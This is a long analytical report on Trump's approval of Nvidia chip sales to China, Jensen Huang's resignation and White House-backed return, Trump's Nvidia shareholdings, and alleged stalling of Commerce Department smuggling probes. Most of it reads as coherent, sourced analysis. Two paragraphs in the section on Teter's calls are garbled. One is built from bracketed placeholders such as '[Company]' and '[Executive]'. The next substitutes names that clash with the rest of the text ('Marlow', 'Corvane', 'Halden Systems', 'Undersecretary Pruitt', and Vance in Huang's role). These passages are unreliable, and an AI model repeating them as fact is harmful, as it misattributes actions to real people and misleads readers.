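Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips in the period the records cover, and BIS approved about a quarter. Officials may have resisted some requests, or they may not yet have reached many of the applications. The choice of buyers may worry critics more than the number of chips. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD appear on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged military companies, though the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved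 Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

### Other reasons Trump had to approve the sales

Trade negotiations with China probably explain the H20 reversal better than the H200 approval. In July 2025 Washington wanted magnets, China wanted fewer restrictions, and Lutnick said the chip was part of the exchange. When Trump approved the H200 that December, he had a truce with Xi to protect and said he had told Xi about the decision. But a concession is useful in a negotiation only if the other side wants it, and China seems not to have wanted this one much. Beijing had already discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, and it later restricted imports of the H200.

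Relations with Beijing affected how Trump thought about chips in general. In November 2026 he suggested that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. "I understand both sides of it," he said, in remarks ABC News published. A president who thinks this way might loosen a chip rule, or put off tightening one, even if he had never met Huang.

Trump also had advisers who favoured selling older chips, including Sacks and Lutnick, but their role is difficult to separate from Huang's influence. Lutnick was one of Huang's two main contacts in the administration, and the New York Times described Sacks as Huang's ally. If Huang helped convince the advisers and they convinced Trump, Huang influenced the decision indirectly. They could equally have reached the same view without him, as Ben Thompson did.

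The revenue gave Trump his own reason to allow the sales, and he has talked about the government taking a stake in Nvidia, telling the New York Post, "Maybe I should do it." Money explains the terms of the H200 approval well but the approval itself less well, because Trump had let H20 sales go ahead with no lawful way to collect his 15%, and the administration was still issuing H20 licences when Nvidia declined to pay.

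### Persuasion, access and payment

People who say that Huang's relationship with Trump changed the rules may mean any of three things, each with different evidence: that he persuaded Trump, that his access got his argument heard when his opponents' arguments were not, or that Nvidia's payments bought the decisions.

The timing of the meetings is weaker evidence of Huang's influence than it seems. He and Trump met or appeared together in at least seven months of 2025, so nearly any decision that year would have come within a few weeks or months of a meeting. A pending decision may also have prompted some of the meetings. If Trump wanted to know how large a fee Nvidia could afford, Huang was the obvious person to ask.

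The best evidence that Huang persuaded Trump is the revenue share, because Trump described a conversation in which his own position moved. Trump's arguments also resembled Huang's. When he defended the H20 deal in August 2025, he called the chip obsolete and said China already had something similar, which is close to what Huang had been telling reporters. His remark about Blackwell in Shenzhen matches Huang's principle that America should always have the newest chips first and sell the older ones. Trump could have picked this up from Sacks or Lutnick, but Huang made the argument before they did, and Trump listened to him.

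Executives routinely lobby presidents, and if Huang's argument was sound, there was nothing wrong with Trump accepting it. Huang's lobbying has also failed at times. He made his case at Mar-a-Lago and lost within days, and he has since made it for Blackwell without success.

The claim about access needs more evidence, because it depends on whether Huang's opponents could also influence Trump. Some had the opportunity. If the Wall Street Journal's account is right, Rubio and others reached Trump before the meeting with Xi and prevailed. Some White House officials also raised security concerns about the H200 before Trump approved it, so he had the chance to hear them. Lawmakers had less access. After Trump announced the H200 decision, the House China committee had to ask the Commerce Department for a briefing on the analysis behind it.

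Huang said he generally took Trump's calls alone. A chip expert at BIS can object to a doubtful claim made in a meeting, but not to one made on a call the expert doesn't know about. Trump may have checked Huang's claims with his staff afterwards. If the Commerce Department has kept its records for July, August and December 2025, they should show whether he did.

The strongest evidence that Huang's access helped Nvidia comes from August 2025. Nvidia had already persuaded the administration but was still waiting for licences, which it received two days after Huang met Trump. A smaller exporter with a stalled application would have had to keep waiting, so access was a real advantage even if Trump never changed his mind that week.

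The timing mostly does not support the claim that Nvidia's payments bought the decisions. Trump promised the H20 licences in July and BIS issued them in August, but Nvidia first pledged money to the ballroom on 7 October, by Blumenthal's dates. Its earlier donation to the inauguration did not prevent the April restriction. Trump allowed H200 sales to China after Nvidia raised its ballroom pledge around 1 November, but he was already willing to let China buy older chips by then. He continued to refuse sales of Blackwell, which was worth far more to Nvidia.

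None of this rules out a corrupt motive in December. Trump might have approved the H200 partly out of gratitude, or sooner than he otherwise would have. Huang denies any connection, and the case for one still rests on the approval coming five weeks after a pledge.

AMD's treatment is some evidence that Huang's friendship with Trump was not the whole explanation, since Trump might otherwise have been expected to favor Nvidia and leave its competitor waiting. The August 2025 deal covered AMD on the same 15% terms, and by May 2026 AMD had approval to sell 300,000 chips in China, a little over half of Nvidia's number. However, BIS bases its rules on what a chip can do, and any company whose chip falls under the limit can apply, so AMD may have used a rule that Huang won for Nvidia.

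## Trump's role in Huang's return to Nvidia, and officials' Nvidia shares

Trump's most visible favour to Huang was helping him return to Nvidia. The board took Huang back on 23 November 2026, eleven days after he resigned, once the administration had assured the directors that he was no danger to national security. Trump has claimed credit for the return. He also owns Nvidia shares, which fell by about a quarter after the resignation and regained nearly all of that loss on the day Huang returned.

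### From resignation to return

Huang was in favor at the White House that autumn. On 8 October, three weeks before the spy allegation became public, Trump presented him with the National Medal of Science at a summit in Washington, according to ABC News' *Trump owned at least $12 million in Nvidia stock* (2026). Five weeks later, Huang stepped down as the directors were preparing to remove him, according to Talking Points Memo's *JD Vance’s Role in the Nvidia Affair Revealed in Closed Door Testimony* (2026).

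At first, Trump was mild in public about Huang's return to Nvidia. Around 16 November, he said that he "would not mind" if Nvidia reinstated Huang and that Huang had "learned a big lesson", according to CBS News' *Trump says he "would not mind" if Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang* (2026).

The board ruled that out the next day, but it was divided, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia’s board before Jensen Huang’s return*. The news site Semafor reported that a group of directors kept pushing to bring Huang back. The directors who opposed him then lost a leading candidate to replace him when Rene Haas, the chief executive of the chip designer Arm, signed a new contract. The share price had also dropped steeply, which gives any board a reason to reconsider. Trump may well have tipped the decision, but some directors already wanted Huang back.

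The directors voted unanimously to back Huang late on Sunday 22 November, according to Semafor's unnamed source. The board announced that, after hearing from senior officials in Washington, it was confident he posed no national security risk.

Trump's account of what the government told the directors is weaker than that. He told CNBC that they had asked for assurance and his administration had given it, "at least with everything we know". CBS News' *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia board* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government "has no reason to believe" Huang's return is a risk. The government could truthfully say this even if it had never looked closely at Huang.

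Trump also told CNBC that a "very thorough investigation" had found Huang did "nothing wrong". But the inquiries Blanche has cited were into two of Nvidia's customers, not Huang. They may have been thorough, but they were not about whether a foreign intelligence service could use Nvidia's chief executive in future, the question a board worried about security would most want answered.

Huang's answers to the House raise doubts on that point. According to excerpts chosen by the Select Committee on the CCP, he said he had no idea what type of security clearance he has. He also said he knew nothing about China's Ministry of State Security, the agency that reportedly recruited Alice Huang, or about the laws that can oblige Chinese citizens to help it. Someone that unfamiliar with Chinese intelligence could be an easy target even if he had never done anything wrong. The directors had already voted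 when he gave those answers on 1 December.

### Who spoke to the board

Trump has given several versions of his role. He told CNBC on 23 November, "I convinced them. I made the deal." He also said he had been speaking to the board "directly and indirectly", and then that he had been "represented at the board". When the interviewer pressed him on whether he had personally got on the phone, he answered, "I'd rather not say, you know, who I spoke to."

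Semafor's account is more definite. It reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Trump dialled into the board meeting to argue for Huang hours before the directors reinstated him. The White House then told Semafor that the president was "totally involved", and gave Newsweek the same statement, according to Mollman. The statement confirms that Trump played a part, but not that he made the call. PBS News' *Why Trump pushed for Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia* (2026) also reports that he intervened personally. Trump told its White House correspondent before the announcement that he believed Huang had done nothing wrong.

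Ro Khanna, who had questioned Huang in his House interview on 1 December, told CNN that evening that "the biggest thing" Huang had revealed was that Vice President JD Vance "actually made the phone call to Nvidia's board" to assure and persuade the directors. Khanna said he had not known this before and that Vance had "a lot to answer for". Neither the White House nor Vance's office responded to Axios's questions about the call, according to *Huang told lawmakers Vance urged Nvidia board to reinstate him* (Lotz, 2026).

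Yee (2026), in *Jensen Huang Reveals That Vance, Not Trump, Made Call to Nvidia Board*, took this as a contradiction of Trump's boast. But Khanna, as quoted, said only that Vance called, and the board could have heard from both men.

Huang gave a different account under oath in the Senate two days later. He said that Vance had called him and offered to give the board access to the administration, if the directors would find it helpful, so that the administration could assure them Huang's return posed no risk. In Khanna's version, Vance lobbied the directors himself.

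The accounts therefore conflict on whether Trump spoke to the directors in person and whether Vance did. Nearly all of them would fit together if Vance phoned Huang with the offer and then phoned the board, and Trump joined the Sunday meeting by telephone. But no participant has publicly described events in that order, and Trump has declined to say whom he spoke to.

Huang is also a poor witness to the meeting. He was not chief executive at the time, and the directors were discussing whether to rehire him, so he may know only what somebody told him afterwards. The directors know who called, but none of them has testified, which is one reason Ricketts asked for subpoenas.

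There is good evidence that Vance was involved in some way. Trump credited him in the CNBC interview, and Huang described Vance's call under oath. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that Vance's relationships in Silicon Valley, where he once worked as an investor, had helped the administration deal with the board's concerns. His involvement matters because the vice president sees classified intelligence, so if he told the directors that Huang was safe, they had reason to think he was relying on evidence they couldn't see.

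### Warner's questions about the calls

Most of what the public knows about the calls comes from Huang's answers to Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. Warner asked Huang whom he had spoken to between his resignation and his return. "I spoke to Vice President Vance, and I spoke to the president," Huang said, according to Ewall-Wice (2026), in *Sex-Mad CEO Confesses to Secret Emergency Calls With Trump*.

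Huang said Trump had called him twice. In the first call, Trump asked about Huang's family, made sure he was all right, and said he would be "delighted" if Huang came back. Trump told CNBC that the two men had spoken on the Sunday night, before the board announced its decision, and that may have been the second call. Huang said he had spoken to Vance once and did not believe that anyone who reported directly to him at Nvidia had talked to the administration.

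Warner then asked whether Trump or Vance had offered help with the hearings or investigations to come. "Not related to hearings, sir," Huang answered. When Warner asked about the investigations, Huang described Vance's offer of assurances to the board. Warner seemed sceptical and pointed out that the investigations were still going on.

His scepticism was reasonable. The House and Senate had both announced plans to question Huang, and federal investigators were still looking into Megaspeed, one of his former customers. By vouching for him at that point, the administration had made it more embarrassing for its own investigators to find fault with him later. Huang did not say that anyone had promised him or Nvidia leniency.

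The offer also came by an odd route. The directors had to decide whether Huang was a security risk, and by his account the vice president told Huang that the government was ready to clear him. Vance's staff could have contacted the board's lawyers without involving Huang. Perhaps Vance knew Huang and had his number. But as a result, Huang learned of the government's support before the directors did or at the same time.

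Warner then asked whether Huang had known that Trump and Lutnick's family had invested in Nvidia, and Huang replied, "I did not, sir." Warner asked whether Trump had ever mentioned investing his own money in the company. "Not one time, sir," Huang answered, adding that the subject had never come up with Lutnick or Lutnick's family either.

Huang's answer is believable if he meant that he didn't know when he took the calls. Trump's shareholding appeared in public disclosure forms, but a chief executive with millions of shareholders has no particular reason to look up one of them. It would be much harder to believe that he still didn't know on the day of the hearing, because several news organisations had already written about the president's shares and Warren had mentioned both holdings in her opening statement that morning.

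Warner last raised the recovery in the share price, asking whether Huang had really had no idea that his reinstatement might personally benefit senior officials. "No, sir," Huang said. He said he thought Trump had helped because the president believes that "I am good for Nvidia, and Nvidia is good for the industry." He said he did not believe Trump expects anything in return.

### Warnock's question about a deal

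Senator Raphael Warnock asked why Huang's return mattered so much to Trump. Huang said that Trump had made no deal with him in exchange for the help, and that if Trump claimed otherwise, Warnock would have to ask the president why.

When Trump said "I made the deal", he probably meant that he had persuaded the directors. In the CNBC interview the phrase directly follows "I convinced them", and Trump often calls any success in negotiation a deal. He might instead have meant that Huang or Nvidia gave something in return for his support, which is what Warnock was asking about, but no evidence has emerged that Huang promised anything.

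Even without a deal, Huang would have good reason to feel grateful to Trump. Huang had just regained one of the most powerful jobs in business, and Trump had publicly taken credit for it.

### What Trump's disclosures show about his shares

American presidents must publish what they own once a year and report their trades in shares and bonds throughout the year. They report each value as a range, such as $100,001 to $250,000, so outsiders can calculate only a minimum and a maximum. The trade reports also arrive weeks after the trades. For these reasons, news organisations have published very different figures for Trump's stake in Nvidia without necessarily contradicting each other.

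The Washington Post calculated a range for Trump's Nvidia holding at two dates, as reported in EconoTimes' *Disclosure Review Suggests Trump Held Up to $62 Million in Nvidia Stock* (2026). ABC News took a minimum from his annual disclosure for 2025. Mollman's *Trump Discloses Hundreds of Stock Trades, Including Nvidia, SpaceX* (2026) adds up the trades for September 2026, the latest month available.

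| Date | Trump's Nvidia shares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $615,000 to $1.3 million held | Washington Post, in EconoTimes |
| End of 2025 | At least $12 million held | ABC News |
| End of August 2026 | $13 million to $62 million held | Washington Post, in EconoTimes |
| September 2026 | Up to $380,000 bought and up to $15,000 sold | Mollman |

Most of the stake therefore dates from his second term. The New York Times reported on 30 November 2026 that his accounts had made at least 80 purchases of Nvidia stock and debt since January 2025, worth as much as $80.5 million. As Shalev (2026) explains, that figure is the most the accounts could have spent on purchases, and they also sold. The article's headline, *Trump’s Nvidia Stake Jumps To $80.5 Million*, makes it sound like the size of the holding.

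How much they sold is less clear. ABC News counted more than three dozen Nvidia trades in the first nine months of 2026, in which the accounts bought and sold millions of dollars of stock. The small sale in September suggests that Trump's managers were not selling off the accounts' Nvidia stock before the scandal broke. The public does not yet know what they did in November. Federal law requires the president to report a trade within 45 days, so reports covering the eleven days of Huang's absence are due by early January.

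White House spokesman Davis Ingle told ABC News that outside financial institutions manage Trump's portfolio, using computer models that copy recognised stock indexes. He said neither Trump nor his family can direct the investments or provide input on them. That is plausible, because Nvidia is one of the largest companies in any broad index of American shares. An account that copies such an index has to own a lot of Nvidia stock and buy more whenever money comes in.

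The trades that still attracted attention included two purchases worth up to $350,000, which Trump's accounts made on 2 September, the day Nvidia signed an agreement to acquire Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mollman notes that the disclosure does not establish that Trump directed any trade or used inside information. The timing is also weaker evidence of insider trading than it looks, because news of an acquisition often does little for the buyer's share price.

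Richard Painter, who was President George W. Bush's chief ethics lawyer, told Newsweek that holdings like these raise two concerns. Trump might trade on government information that other investors don't have, or he or his appointees might adopt policies that raise the value of what he owns. If Ingle's account is right, Trump doesn't choose when to buy and sell, which largely resolves the concern about trading. The concern about policy remains because Trump knows he owns Nvidia shares and gains when they rise, no matter who bought them.

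### The family businesses

Trump's sons also have business links with Nvidia. They are officers of firms that have invested alongside Nvidia in several technology companies, according to a New York Times passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Family's Ties to Nvidia Draw Questions and Criticism* (2026). The family could therefore profit if Nvidia's plans succeed under Huang. International Business Times' *Trump's Nvidia Connections Run Deeper Than Stock Holdings* (2026) reports nearly a dozen financial connections between Nvidia and Trump-linked businesses. One of them, according to Shalev, links a company of Eric Trump's to a Texas plant that Nvidia will reportedly lease.

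A family with stakes in young AI companies has reason to stay on good terms with Nvidia's chief executive, because Nvidia can help such companies by giving them money, chips or orders. Investing in the same start-up as Nvidia does not make the family a part-owner of Nvidia, however. Both investors gain if the start-up does well, but Nvidia's share price could rise without making the start-up more valuable. Ingle's statement about independent managers covers the president's portfolio, not the sons' firms.

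The evidence about Lutnick is much thinner. Talking Points Memo reports that his family's firm has owned Nvidia stock. Lutnick ran the Wall Street firm Cantor Fitzgerald before he joined the government, and in 2025 he agreed to pass his stake to trusts for his children. Such a firm can hold shares for clients or for a few days' trading as well as for its owners' long-term benefit, so the report does not establish that the Lutnicks stood to gain from Huang's return. Warner did not give a figure when he raised the subject.

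### What Huang's exit and return did to the shares

Nvidia's shares closed more than 31% higher on 23 November, recovering nearly everything they had lost since 12 November, ABC News reported. A holding worth $10 million before the resignation would have been worth about $7.6 million when the board met that Sunday night, and just under $10 million at Monday's close.

By the same calculation, if Trump's holding was worth $13 million on the eve of the resignation, the low end of the August estimate, he lost about $3 million on paper and regained nearly all of it. If it was worth $62 million, the high end, he lost and regained almost $15 million. These figures are rough, and nobody without access to his accounts can be more exact, because the share price moved between August and November and his managers may have traded.

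CBS News' *Trump owned millions in Nvidia stock* (2026) said Trump had a personal stake in the company's "roller coaster ride" and stood to profit handsomely from Huang's return. The same was true of anyone who held Nvidia shares on the Sunday. However, the return recovered only most of an earlier loss, leaving Trump's shares worth slightly less than on the day before the resignation.

Trump also had wider reasons to want Nvidia's share price to recover. Its fall had been hurting the retirement savings of many Americans, and presidents tend to be blamed for such losses. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, rose by 4.73% on the same day, and the more technology-heavy Nasdaq rose by over 6.5%. Three days later, in remarks that Shalev quotes, Trump said he had been "a little concerned" by "some pretty big dips". He might have been thinking of his own money, the country's, or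 both.

### Which officials the conflict-of-interest law covers

The main federal law on conflicts of interest, section 208 of the criminal code, makes it a crime for an executive-branch official to take a substantial part in a government matter that affects his own financial interests. The interests of a spouse or a child under 18 count as his own. An official who owns shares in an affected company can sell them, stay out of the matter or, in some cases, get a written waiver. Small holdings are exempt, and for a decision about one particular company the limit is generally $15,000 of its shares. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the official broke the law wilfully.

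This law does not apply to the president or the vice president. The Justice Department took that view in 1974, and Congress wrote the exemption into law in 1989. The reasoning is that other officials can hand a decision to a colleague, but nobody else can exercise the president's constitutional powers. So Trump could lawfully approve H200 sales while owning Nvidia shares, and the law would not have applied to Vance, whatever he owned. Trump and Vance are the only officials publicly named as making calls about Huang's return.

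Other laws do bind the president. He must disclose his trades, and the STOCK Act of 2012 forbids him to trade on secret government information. Bribery is a crime for him too, though a prosecutor would have to prove a corrupt exchange, and in 2024 the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity for official acts. Another statute forbids officials, including the president, to interfere in a private company's hiring, but only when they do it solely because of party politics, and nobody has suggested that Trump wanted Huang back for that reason.

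Lutnick is not exempt from the conflict-of-interest law. Without a waiver, a commerce secretary who personally owned a substantial number of Nvidia shares and helped decide whether to give Nvidia an export licence would probably be committing a crime. But the reports about Lutnick concern his family's firm, and the law does not cover shares that belong only to an official's adult children. Federal ethics rules do forbid officials to use their position for a relative's private gain, and an official who breaks them can lose his job but not go to prison.

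On 17 December, senators can ask Lutnick about the three facts that matter in his case: whether he kept any financial interest in the firm, what Nvidia shares it held while his department was considering Nvidia's licences, and what part he played in those decisions. Section 208 also covers any lower-ranking official who owned Nvidia shares and helped prepare the assurances to Nvidia's board, but the administration has not named the people involved.

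### Why the return cannot explain the earlier export decisions

Trump gave Huang more help in November than most chief executives who lose their jobs in a scandal could expect, and this is the clearest sign of how much Trump values him. Trump called Huang twice, let his administration vouch for him while Congress was investigating, and accepted criticism from his own party for it.

Trump allowed sales of the H20 in the summer of 2025 and approved the H200 that December, so a favour he did in November 2026 can't have caused either decision. Nor can Nvidia have given money in 2025 to secure that favour, since nobody then knew that Huang would need rescuing. To use the reinstatement as evidence about the export rules, Warren and Van Hollen have to argue that Trump was already just as devoted to Huang a year earlier. Although he may have been, by November 2026 the two men had spent another year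 getting to know each other, including a trip to China together, and the falling stock market gave Trump a reason to act that he hadn't had in 2025.

Trump supported Huang but did not back everything Nvidia wanted. Even that month, BIS tightened its rules and Trump again ruled out Blackwell sales to China.

Trump's accounts were buying Nvidia shares during 2025, while he was deciding what the company could sell. By the end of that year, three weeks after he approved the H200, he held at least $12 million worth. Unlike his help in November, this financial interest existed while he was making those decisions. But it was small compared with the rest of his fortune. If the H200 approval had raised Nvidia's share price by 2%, a $12 million holding would have gained $240,000. If he had mainly wanted to raise the value of his shares, he would also have had a strong reason to approve Blackwell, the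 chip Nvidia most wanted to sell.

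## Whether the Commerce Department held back enforcement

The administration could also have helped Nvidia by enforcing export rules less strictly against customers suspected of sending its chips to China. Unnamed officials told reporters that this happened in 2025, and they blamed Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. The department denies it. There is fairly good evidence that Nvidia's top lawyer had unusual access to Kessler during the Megaspeed investigation, and BIS was slow to blacklist Megaspeed. There is little evidence that Trump was involved.

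### How BIS investigates suspected diversion

An investigation often starts with a tip or an oddity in trade data, such as a new company ordering more servers than it could plausibly use. BIS agents ask the seller what it shipped and to whom, and they can issue a subpoena if it refuses to answer. They may then arrange an end-use check, in which officials visit the data centre and compare the machines there with the sales records. The check requires the host government's cooperation and shows only what is in the building that day.

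BIS can fine companies itself, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. Commerce can also put a foreign company on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Anyone who wants to send that company controlled American goods then needs a licence, which officials usually refuse. To list a company, a committee chaired by Commerce needs reasonable cause to believe that it threatens American security or foreign policy, which is a much lower standard than a prosecutor must meet to win a conviction.

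Sellers also have duties. In a March 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren and Banks cited BIS guidance that treats "self-blinding", or avoiding bad news about a customer, as an aggravating factor. Huang's assurance that Nvidia had not sold to anyone "it believed" was diverting chips is therefore a weaker defence than it sounds, although nobody has shown that Nvidia deliberately avoided such information.

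### The Megaspeed investigations

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, slightly below Scribner's figure. Commerce began investigating the company in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department in The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Teter told the House US authorities first asked for records about Megaspeed in late 2024.

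In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, US agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the two departments described as its chief executive at the time. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month.

Up to that point, BIS seems to have done its job. It investigated a large Nvidia customer while Jensen Huang was on good terms with the president, and Nvidia cut the customer off soon after the request for records.

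The New York Times reported on 9 November 2026 that the Commerce Department's Megaspeed inquiry had come to a "sudden halt" in the second half of 2025, as quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). The Justice Department then took over the case at its own request, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), which summarises the newspaper's account. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book".

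A transfer like this isn't suspicious in itself, because a criminal case has to reach prosecutors eventually. But no charges were public by 1 December 2026. According to Hanson (2026), in *Ro Khanna calls for Howard Lutnick impeachment over Nvidia scandal*, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List only on 23 November. That was seventeen months after the inspection and followed demands for action from both parties.

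The delay mattered because Nvidia's refusal to sell to Megaspeed did not stop other companies from supplying it. A listing would have required computer makers that use Nvidia's chips to get a licence first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that Commerce "had the pen" on the blacklisting while other agencies pressed it to act. Bessent is not neutral, because he led the trade talks with China, which may have caused the delay.

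Singapore police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role at Megaspeed. The government also barred her from returning. Investigations into the company and six other people continue.

CBS News' *Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for months* quotes sources who complained that Singapore, which had held her passport for eight months, had asked the United States for help and received little. The joint inspection shows that the United States helped at one stage, so the complaint, if accurate, may concern the period after the Commerce inquiry reportedly stopped.

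Nobody has publicly proved that Megaspeed diverted chips. Nvidia says it found no evidence, though its staff never saw inside all the boxes. Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A count that matched Nvidia's serial numbers would be strong evidence that Megaspeed still has the chips, but it would not show who had been renting them.

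### What CBS News reported

On the morning of the Senate hearing, CBS News published the broadest allegation so far, in Boswell and Vincent's *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*. Citing four people familiar with Commerce's enforcement arm, the report alleged that Lutnick and Kessler had repeatedly blocked scrutiny of foreign companies suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China.

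One source said there had been "50 or 60 investigations" involving Nvidia chips and other companies, according to the summary in Raw Story's *'This stinks to high heavens'* (2026). The source said the investigations were "macheted down" after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives, including Teter and Jensen Huang. A former official said, "Cases died inside Commerce." Some investigators reportedly grew so frustrated that they took their cases to the FBI.

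Commerce opened one of the cases, into Super Micro Computer, and the Justice Department later charged the company's co-founder with smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, which he denies. A former law enforcement official told CBS, "You don't normally bring a partner in unless you are really stopped up." If officials obstructed the case, they delayed the prosecution but did not prevent it, and more chips may have reached China in the meantime.

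Lutnick answered "Fake News!" on X, and a spokesman called any claim that Lutnick had interfered "completely false". Nvidia did not respond to CBS. The department could answer much better by disclosing how many diversion cases it closed in 2025, who closed them and why.

The sources were in a position to know, but the public can't tell how many of them saw the decisions firsthand. Only one source gave the figure of 50 or 60 cases. Some may also resent how Lutnick ran the department. The New York Times and Bloomberg have published accounts consistent with theirs, although all three outlets may have spoken to some of the same people.

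At the hearing, Warren based her remark about muzzled investigators on press reports, so it does not corroborate them. But she had suspected a problem well before the scandal. On 23 July 2026, she used her power under the Export Control Reform Act to demand enforcement records from Kessler, according to a letter written four days later and published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

The closest support for the word "muzzled" is a Bloomberg report that, for a time in 2025, BIS staff had to send every request concerning Nvidia through Kessler. This would have let him stop any request he disliked, but nobody has said publicly how many he stopped.

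### Teter's calls and Huang's part in them

Teter's contact with Kessler is the best-documented link between Nvidia and the stalled cases. Bloomberg reported that Teter called Kessler in the summer of 2025 to ask whether BIS had played a role in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. The rule about sending requests through Kessler came in the following weeks. In August, the New York Times reported, Teter emailed the agents on the Megaspeed case that Kessler had given him permission to contact them.

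Commerce told Newsweek that Kessler had not given Nvidia prior authorisation to contact investigators, Hanson reported. So either the department is wrong or Teter is, perhaps because he misunderstood something Kessler had told him. Their emails should settle the question.

One of CBS's sources claimed that the two men spoke several times a day. There may be an innocent reason for such frequent contact, because Nvidia was waiting that summer for its H20 licences, which Kessler's bureau issued. But the licences don't explain why a lawyer for Nvidia was asking about the detention of a customer's executive.

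After Teter's House interview, Moolenaar and Mast said Nvidia had engaged with the US government "in response to Alice Huang's request for information" about Singapore's investigation, according to Gooding. They questioned whether Jensen Huang was having the company "take improper actions" for her and for Megaspeed. If their description is accurate, Nvidia made inquiries to the US government on behalf of a woman whose company was under investigation for possible smuggling.

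[Company] has said that [Executive] did not know about the affair when he called [Official]. That helps [Executive], but [CEO] did know, and he has said that [Partner] phoned him to ask about her detention. If he passed her question to [Executive], he used his company's standing with the government to help his lover, whether or not the call changed anything at [Agency].

The two men also disagree about when Huang learned that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Teter testified that he told Huang "right away", adding, "I told him that we should do it, and he accepted it." Huang had told the House a day earlier that he did not know until "quite a bit later", according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026).

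Marlow's version is better for Vance in one way, because in it he agrees to cut off his lover's company. But it also means Vance knew his own lawyer distrusted Corvane when Halden Systems approached Undersecretary Pruitt about her. One of them may have misremembered a conversation from eighteen months earlier.

Huang's direct link to Lutnick is weaker. CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* quotes critics who ask whether the two men's friendship led to lax oversight. Huang has described a handful of meetings a year, which is consistent with the "repeated meetings" that CBS's source described and would be enough to ask for a favour. But no public record shows what they discussed. Lutnick's family firm has also owned Nvidia stock, though it is unclear how much or when.

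### Whether Trump was involved

None of the officials quoted above said that Trump had ordered anyone to drop a case. Writing about the export rules in *Scoop*, Caputo and Curi (2026) cited sources who said that Trump had three times approved action to curb Nvidia's chip sales to China, while Lutnick stalled. If that is right, Lutnick was easier on Nvidia than the president wanted.

That report appeared on 11 November 2026, when people around Trump had good reason to blame someone else. It also concerned new restrictions, and a president might want tighter rules without knowing about individual investigations. Still, the report is hard to reconcile with the idea that Lutnick was protecting Nvidia on Trump's orders.

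Even without an order, officials might have been lenient with Nvidia because they knew Huang could speak to the president. This effect of the relationship would be very hard to detect, and so far it is only a guess.

### Staffing, trade talks and weak evidence

BIS was struggling to function in 2025, whatever its leaders thought of Nvidia. Sources told Marine Link midway through the year that the bureau was nearly paralysed after its leaders pushed out experts and other staff resigned or took buyouts. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reported that staff turnover was nearly 20% and that the bureau was processing about a quarter fewer licences.

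Those delays hurt Nvidia, whose H20 licences were among those stuck at the bureau, so a wish to please the company can't explain the whole slowdown. Former employees in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* also described "chaos" and "micromanaging". A boss who insists on approving everything can hold up a smuggling case without meaning to protect anybody. But a shortage of staff doesn't explain why every request about one company had to go through the head of the bureau.

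Lutnick's defenders can point to his support in April 2026 for a budget request that would add 290 export enforcement agents and 23 support specialists at a cost of nearly $152 million, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). He called BIS "our key defense" against Chinese attempts to get the best American chips. It would be strange to ask for so many agents if he wanted enforcement to fail. However, the request came after the year in which the cases reportedly stalled, and new agents would not help if their superiors stopped their investigations.

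Trade talks may explain why blacklisting was slow. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had told BIS to avoid tough moves against China during the negotiations. That November, as part of Trump's truce with Xi, the bureau suspended for a year a rule that extended the Entity List to companies majority-owned by those already on it. Adding a company with Chinese roots to the list might have angered Beijing because it is a public act. The talks are a poorer explanation for the stalled investigations, since BIS can request an American company's sales records without announcing it.

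Some of the cases may also have been weak. Diversion happens abroad, where American agents have no powers of their own, and many leads produce nothing. If most of the 50 or 60 investigations rested on little more than a suspicious invoice, it was sensible to close them. But the Super Micro charges show that at least one was serious. Because a listing requires little proof, weak evidence is a poor justification for waiting to list Megaspeed, unless investigators learned something important just before November 2026.

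A depleted bureau and a White House anxious to keep its truce with China could together explain much of the delay without any favour to Huang. But Kessler most needs to explain Teter's calls about Alice Huang and his email to the agents, which those factors do not account for.

### Lutnick's testimony and the call for impeachment

Lutnick wrote on X that he had "nothing to hide" and would see the senators on 17 December. The committee authorised a subpoena in case he stays away, but had not sent it when Huang's hearing ended. CBS News reported that Tillis told colleagues Lutnick's wavering had already brought him "two more holds for Commerce positions", meaning that senators were delaying more of the department's nominees.

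On the evening of 3 December, Ro Khanna called for Lutnick's impeachment. In a video, he accused Lutnick of having "killed investigations and refused to enforce the law", stating as fact what CBS's sources had alleged that morning. He did not say whether he would file articles of impeachment.

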